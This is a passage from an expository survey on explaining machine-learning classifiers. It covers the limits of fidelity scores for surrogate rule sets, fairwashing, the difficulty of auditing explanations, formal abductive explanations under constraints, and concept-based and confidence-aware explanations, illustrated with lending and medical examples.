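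Rewarding short rule sets removed about 95% of the conditions and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary patients. For breast cancer, the network classified every ordinary patient correctly, so the rules' accuracy on these patients equals their fidelity to the network. Rule sets with only one or two conditions matched the network for 94.7% of these patients.

The other rows allow much more disagreement between the rules and the network. For ordinary patients in the diabetes data, the two could agree on between about 47% and 97.5% of cases. Kodavanti and colleagues must have had the exact figures, since their search measures agreement with the network, but their tables give only accuracy on the labels.

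They present the results for extreme patients as a success because the rules were more accurate than the networks. But the rules could only be more accurate by disagreeing with the networks, which made them a worse guide to what the networks do. On the extreme breast cancer patients, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so they must have contradicted it for at least 16.6% of these patients. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's output for an unusual patient would often be misled.

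In a last experiment, the researchers assumed that the original data were no longer available. They generated random patients within the range of each feature and evolved rules solely to match the network's predictions for them. These rules were less accurate on real patients, with accuracy for ordinary heart patients, for example, falling from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network makes poor decisions where it had little training data, and that the rules copied those decisions. If so, the drop in accuracy may partly reflect a closer match with the network in those regions.

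## What does a high fidelity score fail to show?

Suppose a bank's model grants 2% of loan applications. The rule "always refuse" agrees with the model on the other 98%, which gives it higher fidelity than most rule sets in the previous section. Yet the rule uses no features and is wrong about every application the model grants.

Fidelity is an average over a chosen distribution, so common inputs dominate it. If a bank accepts 200 of 10,000 applicants, a rule that always predicts refusal has 98% fidelity. A more useful rule, which correctly predicts 150 of the 200 loans and wrongly predicts a loan for 98 of the 9,800 refused applicants, has a fidelity of about 98.5%.

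| Rule | Fidelity | Agreement on refusals | Agreement on loans | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 98.0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| More useful rule | 98.5% | 99% | 75% | 87% |

The overall scores differ by half a percentage point, but the per-class figures make the difference between the rules obvious. Computing these figures only requires sorting the test inputs by the model's decision. Of the 248 people that even the better rule predicts will get a loan, the bank refuses 98, or about 40%, although the rule's overall score is 98.5%.

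The same problem can affect published rule sets. Kodavanti and colleagues' rule sets end with a default rule that assigns the most common class to any input no other rule covers. That rule alone would agree with the network whenever the network predicts that class. Cavalcante and Rocha report one overall fidelity score per dataset, so a reader can't tell whether the 9.3% of Cora papers on which their rules disagree with the network are spread over all seven topics or mostly belong to one.

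Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "fidelity". *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as a loss, so lower values are better, and for classifiers it compares predicted probabilities instead of classes. A score of 0.1, which would be very poor under the usual definition, would be excellent under this one.

### Where the disagreements lie

A surrogate with high fidelity can still often disagree with the model near the boundary between two classes. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with an income of at least 30,000 euros, and a surrogate puts the threshold at 31,000. If 2% of applicants earn between these amounts, the surrogate's fidelity is 98%. Among applicants who earn within 1,000 euros of the bank's threshold, it is about 50%. Someone who earns 30,500 euros and trusts the surrogate won't apply for a loan that the bank would grant. Measuring fidelity separately for each income band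 would reveal the low fidelity near the threshold.

Disagreements between an explanation and its model can also be concentrated in one group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this on four datasets, using neural networks and logistic regression models. The explanations came from LIME and SHAP, which describe single decisions, and from two global surrogates, a small decision tree and an additive model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows how far fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the average when the model was a neural network.

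| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 6.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 21.4 points | 11.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Re-offending (race) | 0.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

Most of the gaps are small, and the very large ones all come from the bar exam data. Those data have five racial groups in a test set of about 2,000 people, so the figures for the smallest groups are uncertain. The worst of five groups will also tend to look worse than the worst of two. SHAP had no gaps when it could use all the features, but it did when it could use only a few. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest, and giving the tree equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably help.

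Equal fidelity across groups doesn't prove that an explanation is good. When Balagopalan and colleagues used only the bar exam features that carried no information about race, every model gave all students the same prediction. The fidelity gaps between groups disappeared because a constant prediction is easy for an explanation to match.

A surrogate whose fidelity differs between groups can make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for them. Suppose a bank's model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, and equal numbers of each apply. A surrogate that matches the model for all men but wrongly approves a further 8% of women has a fidelity of 96%, yet it shrinks the gap in approval rates from ten points to two. *Characterizing the risk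 of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports surrogates on four real datasets that showed less than half of a model's unfairness, with fidelity above 81% on one dataset and above 90% on the others.

### When the population changes

A fidelity score applies to the population that supplied the test inputs. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) built explanations of a neural network from one state's bail records, one school district's pupils or one county's patients, then measured fidelity on people from another state, district or county. The methods they tested included MUSE, the two-level rule method described earlier, and their own method, ROPE, which looks for rules that still agree with the model after the worst of a range of small changes to the inputs.

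| Data | MUSE: original population | MUSE: new population | ROPE rules: original population | ROPE rules: new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| School | 66% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Health | 79% | 61% | 73% | 69% |

Choosing the rule set with the higher fidelity in the original population would mean picking MUSE all three times, and each time MUSE described the model less accurately in the new population. Lakkaraju and colleagues also built a version of ROPE that fits a separate rule set to each cluster of people. It had higher fidelity than MUSE in both populations, so making an explanation robust doesn't have to lower its fidelity if the explanation can be longer.

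Fidelity can drop within a single region too. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices in areas with the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The network outputs numbers, so Eshbaugh measured fidelity as the share of the variation in its predictions that the surrogate reproduced. This was about 0.65 in the middle and in the richest tenth of areas, but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth, the network became much less accurate, and was now less accurate than the surrogate, but nobody could have noticed this from the fidelity score because it hadn't changed.

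### Rules that leave out what the model uses

A rule set can agree with a model almost everywhere and still give the wrong reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such rules change people's trust in a model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students rejected race and gender most often, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

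The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. The model was a readable rule set, so the students could judge it directly. The researchers also made three rule sets that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

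| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Imitation 1 | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Imitation 2 | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
| Imitation 3 | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

Trust varied by 78 points, although the fidelity of the imitations varied by less than two points. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender in the explanations. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning apparently had little effect.

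With about ten students per group, one person's answer changes a percentage by roughly ten points. The paper's headline figure, a 9.8-fold increase in trust, is therefore very imprecise, but the difference between about 10% and at least 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. Six other students could ask for explanations that separated defendants by race or gender, and only one trusted the model.

### Why different rules agree equally well

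The imitations could leave out race and gender because other features carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even at 100% fidelity. Their example uses two numbers that are always equal, but a similar case can arise in lending. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a guarantor, and the applicants with guarantors are exactly those who have an account at the bank. The rule "lend to anyone with an account" then matches the bank's decision on every applicant, so a fidelity score based on these applicants can't show which rule the bank uses.

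The two rules still disagree on half of the feature space, where an applicant has a guarantor or an account but not both. An applicant who opened an account to get a loan would still be refused. If the two features became independent, with half of all applicants having an account and half having a guarantor, the false rule's fidelity would fall from 100% to 50%. The fidelity of a rule that matches the model on the whole feature space would stay at 100%.

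Perfect correlation isn't necessary. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading rule set exists whenever three errors are small:

- the error of the best readable explanation of the model
- the error of the best substitute model that avoids the forbidden features, which counts twice
- the extra error from keeping those features out of a readable explanation of the substitute.

If these errors are 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, some rule set without the forbidden features has a fidelity of at least 97.5%.

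The worst-case measure that ROPE uses gives some protection. If the average worst-case error is $\varepsilon$, the effects of a small change to any one feature on the rules and on the model differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. The false account rule would fail this test, because changing only the account changes the rule's answer but not the bank's.

### Checking explanations from outside

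Someone who can run the model on any test set can measure fidelity directly, but a bank's customers have only the bank's decisions about them and the explanations it sent. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many of these decisions and explanations customers would have to pool to check whether the explanations are true.

In this framework, each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule for that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's conditions, and the rule predicts the same decision for all of them. An explanation fails if the model's decisions differ from the rule's predictions too often within the region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that fail.

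The number of letters needed depends mainly on the explanations' locality $\lambda$, the probability that a random applicant falls within the smallest region, and grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. With far fewer letters, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations, even if all the explanations are as simple as anchors. This bound is close to the best possible, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a number of letters proportional to $1/\lambda$.

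If an explanation covers 10% of applicants, about 100 of every 1,000 letters can be used to test it. Exact explanations often cover far fewer people. Each nine-vote AXp in the congressional example covers one in 512 possible voting records, so if all records were equally likely, finding 100 that fit would take about 51,000 records. For an AXp with 20 yes/no features, it would take more than 100 million. An explanation with more conditions is more likely to be true but harder for outsiders to check.

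Regions can also be tiny even when the model is simple. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data. They expect similar trouble for anchors on images, but think anchors can be audited for tables with few features.

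These results assume that the auditor sees only random applicants. Someone who can submit invented applications can put every query inside one region, so the region's size hardly matters. The obstacle is therefore most serious for customers or campaign groups who can only collect real cases, and much less serious for a regulator with unlimited queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. They add that passing such an audit isn't enough to earn trust, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead.

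*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) explains when auditing anchors is feasible. It studies how to estimate the average decision in each person's region, which such an audit requires. The difficulty depends on how many people one can find who all lie outside each other's regions. If every region covers the whole population, one small sample is enough for all of them, however complicated the model is, but many small, separate regions each need their own data. Even an auditor who knows the model completely may still need this data, because an anchor's precision also depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

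Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a true explanation reveals. For example, "The bank refused you because its model refused you" is perfectly faithful but useless. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex one, where complexity is measured by how well models in the set can fit random labels. Anchors are informative if the model is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree. If an anchor's stated precision is below 100%, a tree of unlimited depth can reach it while giving any answers at a finite number of points, because it can adjust its answers elsewhere.

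This standard is strict because it allows for every possible tree, and banks don't deploy arbitrary ones. But a customer can't know that the model is simple unless the bank discloses it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers state limits on the model's complexity, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region.

### What fidelity is good for

Fidelity remains popular partly because it is easy to compute from a set of inputs and the answers that the model and the rules give for them, without correct labels or access to the model's internals. It also allows a fair comparison of two rule sets, as long as they describe the same model and are tested on the same inputs. A low score is conclusive, unlike a high one, because rules that disagree with a model on 30% of ordinary cases describe it poorly, whatever their other merits.

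An average can also be easier to work with than a guarantee for each input. Bassan and colleagues study sets of features that, when fixed, preserve a model's decisions with high average probability over a dataset. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, though it can lower the probability for a single decision. The one-pass deletion algorithm therefore works again and finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any black box. Under the three-feature lending rule, for example, fixing the guarantor makes a loan less likely for applicant $(1,1,0)$, as shown earlier, but raises the average over all eight applicants from 53% to 81%.

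High average agreement is enough for some purposes. A bank that wants a fast stand-in for a slow model to forecast next month's total lending can accept a 2% disagreement, especially if errors in the two directions cancel out. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them a loan needs an explanation that is true for their case.

### What to report with the score

Readers first need to know whose records the test inputs are, when they date from, and whether they describe real people or random combinations of values. The same rules can score differently on real patients and on random ones like those Kodavanti and colleagues generated. Reporting agreement for each class, alongside the score of a rule that always predicts the most common class, would make a rule that always predicts "refuse" easy to spot.

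Fidelity figures for small groups need a confidence bound because they may be based on few test inputs. Suppose a rule and a model agree on all 3,000 random test inputs, but only 20 of those inputs come from a minority group. The sampling bound given earlier then limits the disagreement rate to about 0.1% overall, but only to about 15% for that group.

Authors should also publish their counterexamples and describe how they searched for them. Unlike a percentage, a list of the inputs on which the rule and model disagree can show what those inputs have in common. They should search beyond ordinary records, either with a solver or by changing one feature at a time. At the bank where everyone with a guarantor has an account, the account rule would match the model on a million real applications but fail on an invented applicant with an account and no guarantor.

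## What does an exact match leave unexplained?

Even when a solver has proved that a DNF agrees with a bank's model on every possible input, the DNF can leave questions unanswered. Some of its conditions may matter only for applicants who could not exist, and a customer who sees one reason for a decision may not know that there were others. The DNF also doesn't show how the model reaches its answers or how close each decision was.

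### Applicants who cannot exist

If guarantors only back people with low debt, high debt alone is enough for the lending rule to refuse $(1,0,0)$, but the standard AXp must also include the missing guarantor.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, remove such conditions by leaving the classifier undefined on impossible inputs. If $C(\mathbf{x})$ means that $\mathbf{x}$ is possible, the guarantee becomes

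$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in F.\ \Big[C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

This is the same as counting every impossible input as a member of class $c$, so existing AXp algorithms work without changes. Counting impossible inputs as members of the other class gives the longest reasons, because each reason must then rule those inputs out.

In their example, a company's model shortlists graduates according to whether they took logic ($L$), knowledge representation ($K$), probability ($P$) and artificial intelligence ($A$). Over all 16 combinations, the model matches

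$$(L \wedge K) \vee (K \wedge P) \vee (\neg L \wedge P \wedge A).$$

But the university requires every student to take probability or logic. Artificial intelligence requires probability, and knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic. For students who follow these rules, the formula shrinks from seven literals to three:

$$K \vee (\neg L \wedge A).$$

Anyone who took knowledge representation also took logic or artificial intelligence, and anyone who took artificial intelligence also took probability, so one of the first two original terms always holds for these students. Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never force reasons to be longer, since every ordinary AXp contains a reason that is sufficient under the constraints. But the short formula is reliable only if the constraints hold. If the university lets someone take knowledge representation and nothing else,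 the formula predicts an interview but the model rejects the student.

Constraints can also produce explanations that have little to do with the model. In a lending example adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, a model uses only a credit agency's "good payer" flag, which the agency sets exactly when at least ten of a person's 20 payment records are good. For an applicant with 20 good records, the flag is an AXp under this constraint, and so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten records, even though the model doesn't use the records.

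Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation fits. They discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. The flag covers everyone with at least ten good records, while an explanation that lists ten particular records covers only some of those people, so only the flag remains. If two explanations cover the same inputs, the strictest version of the definition keeps only one. Gorji and Rubin considered a similar requirement but rejected it because it can eliminate a short reason in favour of a longer one with more coverage.

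Comparing coverage makes the computation harder. In the worst case, according to Cooper and Amgoud:

| Type of explanation | Checking a proposed explanation | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AXp | One SAT call | Trivial (take the whole input) |
| AXp | Several SAT calls | Several SAT calls |
| Coverage-based, under constraints | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | Several calls to a solver for $\Sigma_2^P$ problems |
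| Any of these, on a sample of inputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

"Several" here means a number that grows polynomially with the number of features. The third row is harder because every rival explanation must have some possible input that shows it is invalid or no better. This "for every, there is" pattern defines the class $\Pi_2^P$, while $\Sigma_2^P$ has the reverse order, "there is, for every". Computing a coverage-based explanation on a sample of $N$ inputs with $n$ features takes time of order $N^2n^2$.

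### One reason out of several

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who supplies at least two of three documents: a payslip, a tax return and a bank statement. An applicant who supplies all three has three AXps, one for each pair. A letter that explains the approval using any one of these pairs, such as the payslip and the tax return, is correct, but it may leave the applicant thinking that the third document made no difference.

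Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use a function of this form to separate three roles that a feature can play in a decision. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every AXp, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. All three documents are relevant and none is necessary. In another of their examples, the classifier returns 1 when

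$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

holds, and 0 otherwise. The input $(0,1,0,0)$ gets class 0 and has two AXps, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_4\}$. Here $x_1$ is necessary, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are relevant but not necessary, and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

Testing whether a feature is necessary takes one solver call, which checks whether changing that feature alone can change the class. Relevance is harder to test, because the feature may appear only in AXps that the deletion algorithm would find if it tried features in a different order, and there can be exponentially many AXps. Finding a set of features that guarantees the decision, but no longer does when the feature is removed, proves that the feature is relevant, because every AXp inside that set must contain it.

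Deciding whether a feature is relevant takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for monotone classifiers, even though finding one AXp of a monotone classifier takes at most one query per feature. The problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for a classifier written as a DNF, so someone who has an exact formula may still be unable to tell which features were relevant to a decision.

In the example of the bank that lends to homeowners with a job and to jobless people with a guarantor, the shortest exact formula omits the prime implicant "home and guarantor". An applicant with a job, a home and a guarantor therefore satisfies only the term "job and home". This suggests that the guarantor was irrelevant, although it is part of the applicant's other AXp, "home and guarantor".

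The choice of which AXp to show an applicant matters most when a model discriminates. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the reasons for an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a guarantor and to men with a stable income. A man with both a guarantor and a stable income would get the loan even if he were a woman, so this decision is unbiased. One of his AXps is having a guarantor. The other is being male with a stable income, which reveals that sex can change a decision. If the bank sends him only the first, the explanation is correct but doesn't reveal the discrimination.

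Listing every AXp would prevent this, but the list can be too long to read. Labelling each feature as necessary, relevant or irrelevant takes only one entry per feature. These labels don't show which features work together, so they can only supplement an AXp.

### Exact reasons in an unreadable vocabulary

An AXp for an image lists pixels, often hundreds of them. A solver can confirm that these pixels guarantee the class, but a person reading the list can't tell what in the picture mattered. Two recent lines of work therefore express AXps in larger units.

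Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, start with networks that compare patches of an image with prototypes, which are patches from training images. Each prototype gets an activation, its highest similarity to any patch, and a weighted sum of the activations gives a score for each class. Such networks usually explain a decision by displaying the most active prototypes. In an invented example, the network has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins:

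| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin scores 115 to the emperor's 47, and the network would display the royal's beak as its explanation. But if another picture has the same activation for that beak and activations of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes, the emperor scores 137 to the royal's 115, so the beak alone was not a sufficient reason for the first classification.

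An abductive latent explanation (ALE) adds activations until the class is certain. One version lists the most active prototypes in order, so no unlisted prototype is more active than the last one listed. In the penguin example, listing two prototypes is enough. If the royal's beak has an activation of 8 and the neck patch has 3, the others can have at most 3, and the royal penguin still wins 95 to 81 in the worst case. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but its low activation limits how strong the rest of that evidence can be.

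Real networks needed far more prototypes. The table shows the average number in such an explanation. Training began with ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed when the network was right | Needed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | no errors in the sample |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
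| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that displaying the ten most active prototypes is nearly always misleading for these networks. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations, so a long explanation might warn of an error. Another version of the method lists similarities between particular patches and prototypes. For wrongly classified birds, it had to list all 98,000 similarities.

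The network's design affects these figures. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several other types of network. One of these is PIP-Net, in which each class depends on few prototypes and never has negative weights. Its shortest kind of explanation averaged 18 prototypes for birds, 30 for pets and 103 for flowers, compared with 314, 99 and 199 for the original type of network. Even the shorter explanations consist of image patches without names. The researchers supplied labels such as "royal's beak" to make the example easy to follow, but nothing in training ties a prototype to a human concept.

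Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use named concepts instead. Their method relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It works in these steps:

1. Average CLIP's internal representations of several captions that mention a concept, such as "harbour", to get a vector for that concept.
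2. Translate the vision model's representation of an image into CLIP's space with a linear map.
3. Erase concepts by changing the representation so that it no longer points towards their vectors.
4. Translate the result back and see whether the vision model still predicts the same class.

A concept-based AXp is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same whichever other concepts are erased. "Harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction for some correctly classified pictures of ships, as was "forest" for some pictures of deer.

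With up to 300 concepts, nobody can test every combination. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the model away from its original prediction. One test with every concept outside the explanation erased is then enough. Their experiments support the assumption, but they don't prove it, so the guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary AXp.

Their method often found hundreds of explanations per image, and about 10,000 per image for satellite pictures of lakes that one network mistook for pasture. But a few of these explanations applied very widely. In each of the four groups of images they analysed most closely, at most five explanations covered the whole group when they used the erasure method that worked best for that group. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones did.

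Some common explanations were strange. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for farmland consisted only of "fairy". The model may rely on misleading cues, but the concept vectors or the linear map could also be at fault. Canizales and colleagues suspect the map for the networks with the least plausible explanations. For those networks, one of the three erasure methods often changed the prediction before it had erased anything. An explanation that mentions "harbour" therefore refers to whatever the CLIP vector for "harbour" represents, and a reader has to trust that this is a harbour. Pixel explanations are harder to understand but don't have this ambiguity.

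### What the model decides and how it decides it

Two models that give the same output for every input have the same AXps and the same exact DNFs, even if they compute their outputs differently. One bank might apply the lending rule as a points system, granting a loan when $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 \geq 2$. Another might use a decision tree that first tests for a full guarantee and, if there is none, tests for a stable income and low debt. A reader can't tell which method a bank uses from any explanation in terms of yes/no features.

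The two banks' models can make different decisions if the feature space changes. Suppose both banks start to accept guarantees for half the loan and record them as $x_3 = 0.5$. An applicant with a stable income, high debt and a half guarantee gets $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ points and a loan from the first bank. The second bank refuses the same applicant, who fails its test for a full guarantee and then its test for low debt. The proof that the DNF is an exact match does not cover this applicant, because the original feature space had no half guarantees.

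Most work in formal explainability holds that a classifier's behaviour is enough to explain its decisions. Darwiche and Hirth define a classifier as a Boolean function, and Gorji and Rubin treat the function as independent of how it was learned or implemented. This view is reasonable because the refused applicant wants to know which facts were enough for the refusal and which changes would have led to a loan. Both banks owe the applicant the same answer, and the applicant would learn nothing more about the decision from the weights. The explanation also remains valid if a bank replaces its software with a faster program that computes the same function.

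The opposing view is that an explanation should show why the model behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has developed a version of this view called heuristic explanations. ARC illustrates it with an eight-input circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that always outputs "true". The circuit's exact DNF is "true", and every decision has the empty set as its only AXp. Neither helps explain why such a complicated circuit never outputs "false".

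The circuit always outputs "true" because its bottom half computes the negation of its top half, and the last gate joins the two halves with "or". For any input, one of the halves is true, which is enough to make the output "true".

ARC measures how good such an explanation is by adding the surprise in the facts it identifies to the surprise that remains once we know them, both in bits.

| What we have noticed | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
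|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is "or" | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| One half is the negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, the result has 256 bits of surprise, one for each possible input, because each input could have given either output. An "or" gate outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs, so noticing that gate reduces the surprise. Describing how every gate in one half of the circuit has its opposite in the other half takes 23 bits and removes the rest of the surprise.

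In this example the best explanation amounts to a proof, but ARC doesn't require one. It doubts that proofs can work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all their parts. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. New evidence can overturn such an explanation, which makes it more like the inference about Tim and Harry's reconciliation than like an AXp. The bit counts depend on what we treat as a typical circuit. Here that is a circuit with randomly chosen gates, but ARC has not settled how to define a typical circuit in general.

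The behavioural view seems right for justifying a decision, because if a DNF exactly matches the model, knowledge of the wiring can't add or remove a sufficient reason. But an engineer who wants to repair the model, retrain it or use it on new kinds of input needs to know how it works. That knowledge can also help to obtain an exact match. Checking ARC's circuit without it takes 256 tests, whereas someone who has noticed the two opposite halves doesn't need to run any.

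### How sure the model was

A DNF for a class also leaves out the score behind each decision. At the bank with the points system, the applicant with a stable income (4), low debt (3), a guarantor (2) and an account (1) has 10 points, twice the 5 needed. All four AXps for this loan contain two features, but they guarantee different scores:

| AXp | Lowest score it allows |
|---|---|
| Income and low debt | 7 |
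| Income and guarantor | 6 |
| Income and account | 5 |
| Low debt and guarantor | 5 |

Someone who fits the last explanation might have only just qualified. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) calls this worst case the explanation's minimum confidence threshold. It defines a confidence-aware AXp as a minimal set of features that guarantees both the class and a score at least as far from the boundary as the user requests. Two explanations guarantee the applicant 7 points. One consists of income and low debt, and the other consists of income, guarantor and account.

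The deletion algorithm changes only in its test for dropping a feature. At each step, the solver finds the worst score that the remaining features allow, and the algorithm drops the feature only if that score still meets the target. Fixing more features can never make the worst score worse, so a single pass is enough, which isn't true of probabilistic AXps.

Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees for four datasets, explaining 100 inputs from each class. They converted scores to confidence values between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the boundary between the classes. The table shows averages for the positive class, and its last two columns are for explanations that had to guarantee at least 75% of the input's original score.

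| Dataset (features) | Model's confidence | AXp: features | AXp: guaranteed confidence | Confidence-aware: features | Confidence-aware: guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (10) | 0.84 | 3.5 | 0.59 | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| Income (14) | 0.87 | 4.9 | 0.58 | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| Mushrooms (22) | 0.99 | 3.3 | 0.62 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| Spam (57) | 0.92 | 13.3 | 0.52 | 19.1 | 0.89 |

The model was 92% confident on average about the spam inputs, but the ordinary AXps also covered inputs on which it was barely more than 50% confident. The new explanations, which guarantee higher confidence, were between 38% and 143% longer than the ordinary AXps. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because they compare it with the total number of features. A less demanding confidence target added less length. For mushrooms, guaranteeing a quarter of the original score raised the guaranteed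 confidence from 0.62 to 0.91 and the average length from 3.3 to 4.7 features.

An explanation can sometimes be replaced by another of the same length with a higher guaranteed confidence, as when "income and low debt" replaces "low debt and guarantor" in the bank example. The researchers found such a replacement for between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class.

These values describe the model's score, which can differ from its chance of being right. If a bank's model is overconfident, far more than 5% of the borrowers it approves with 95% confidence may default, and a confidence-aware AXp would still guarantee the 95% score.
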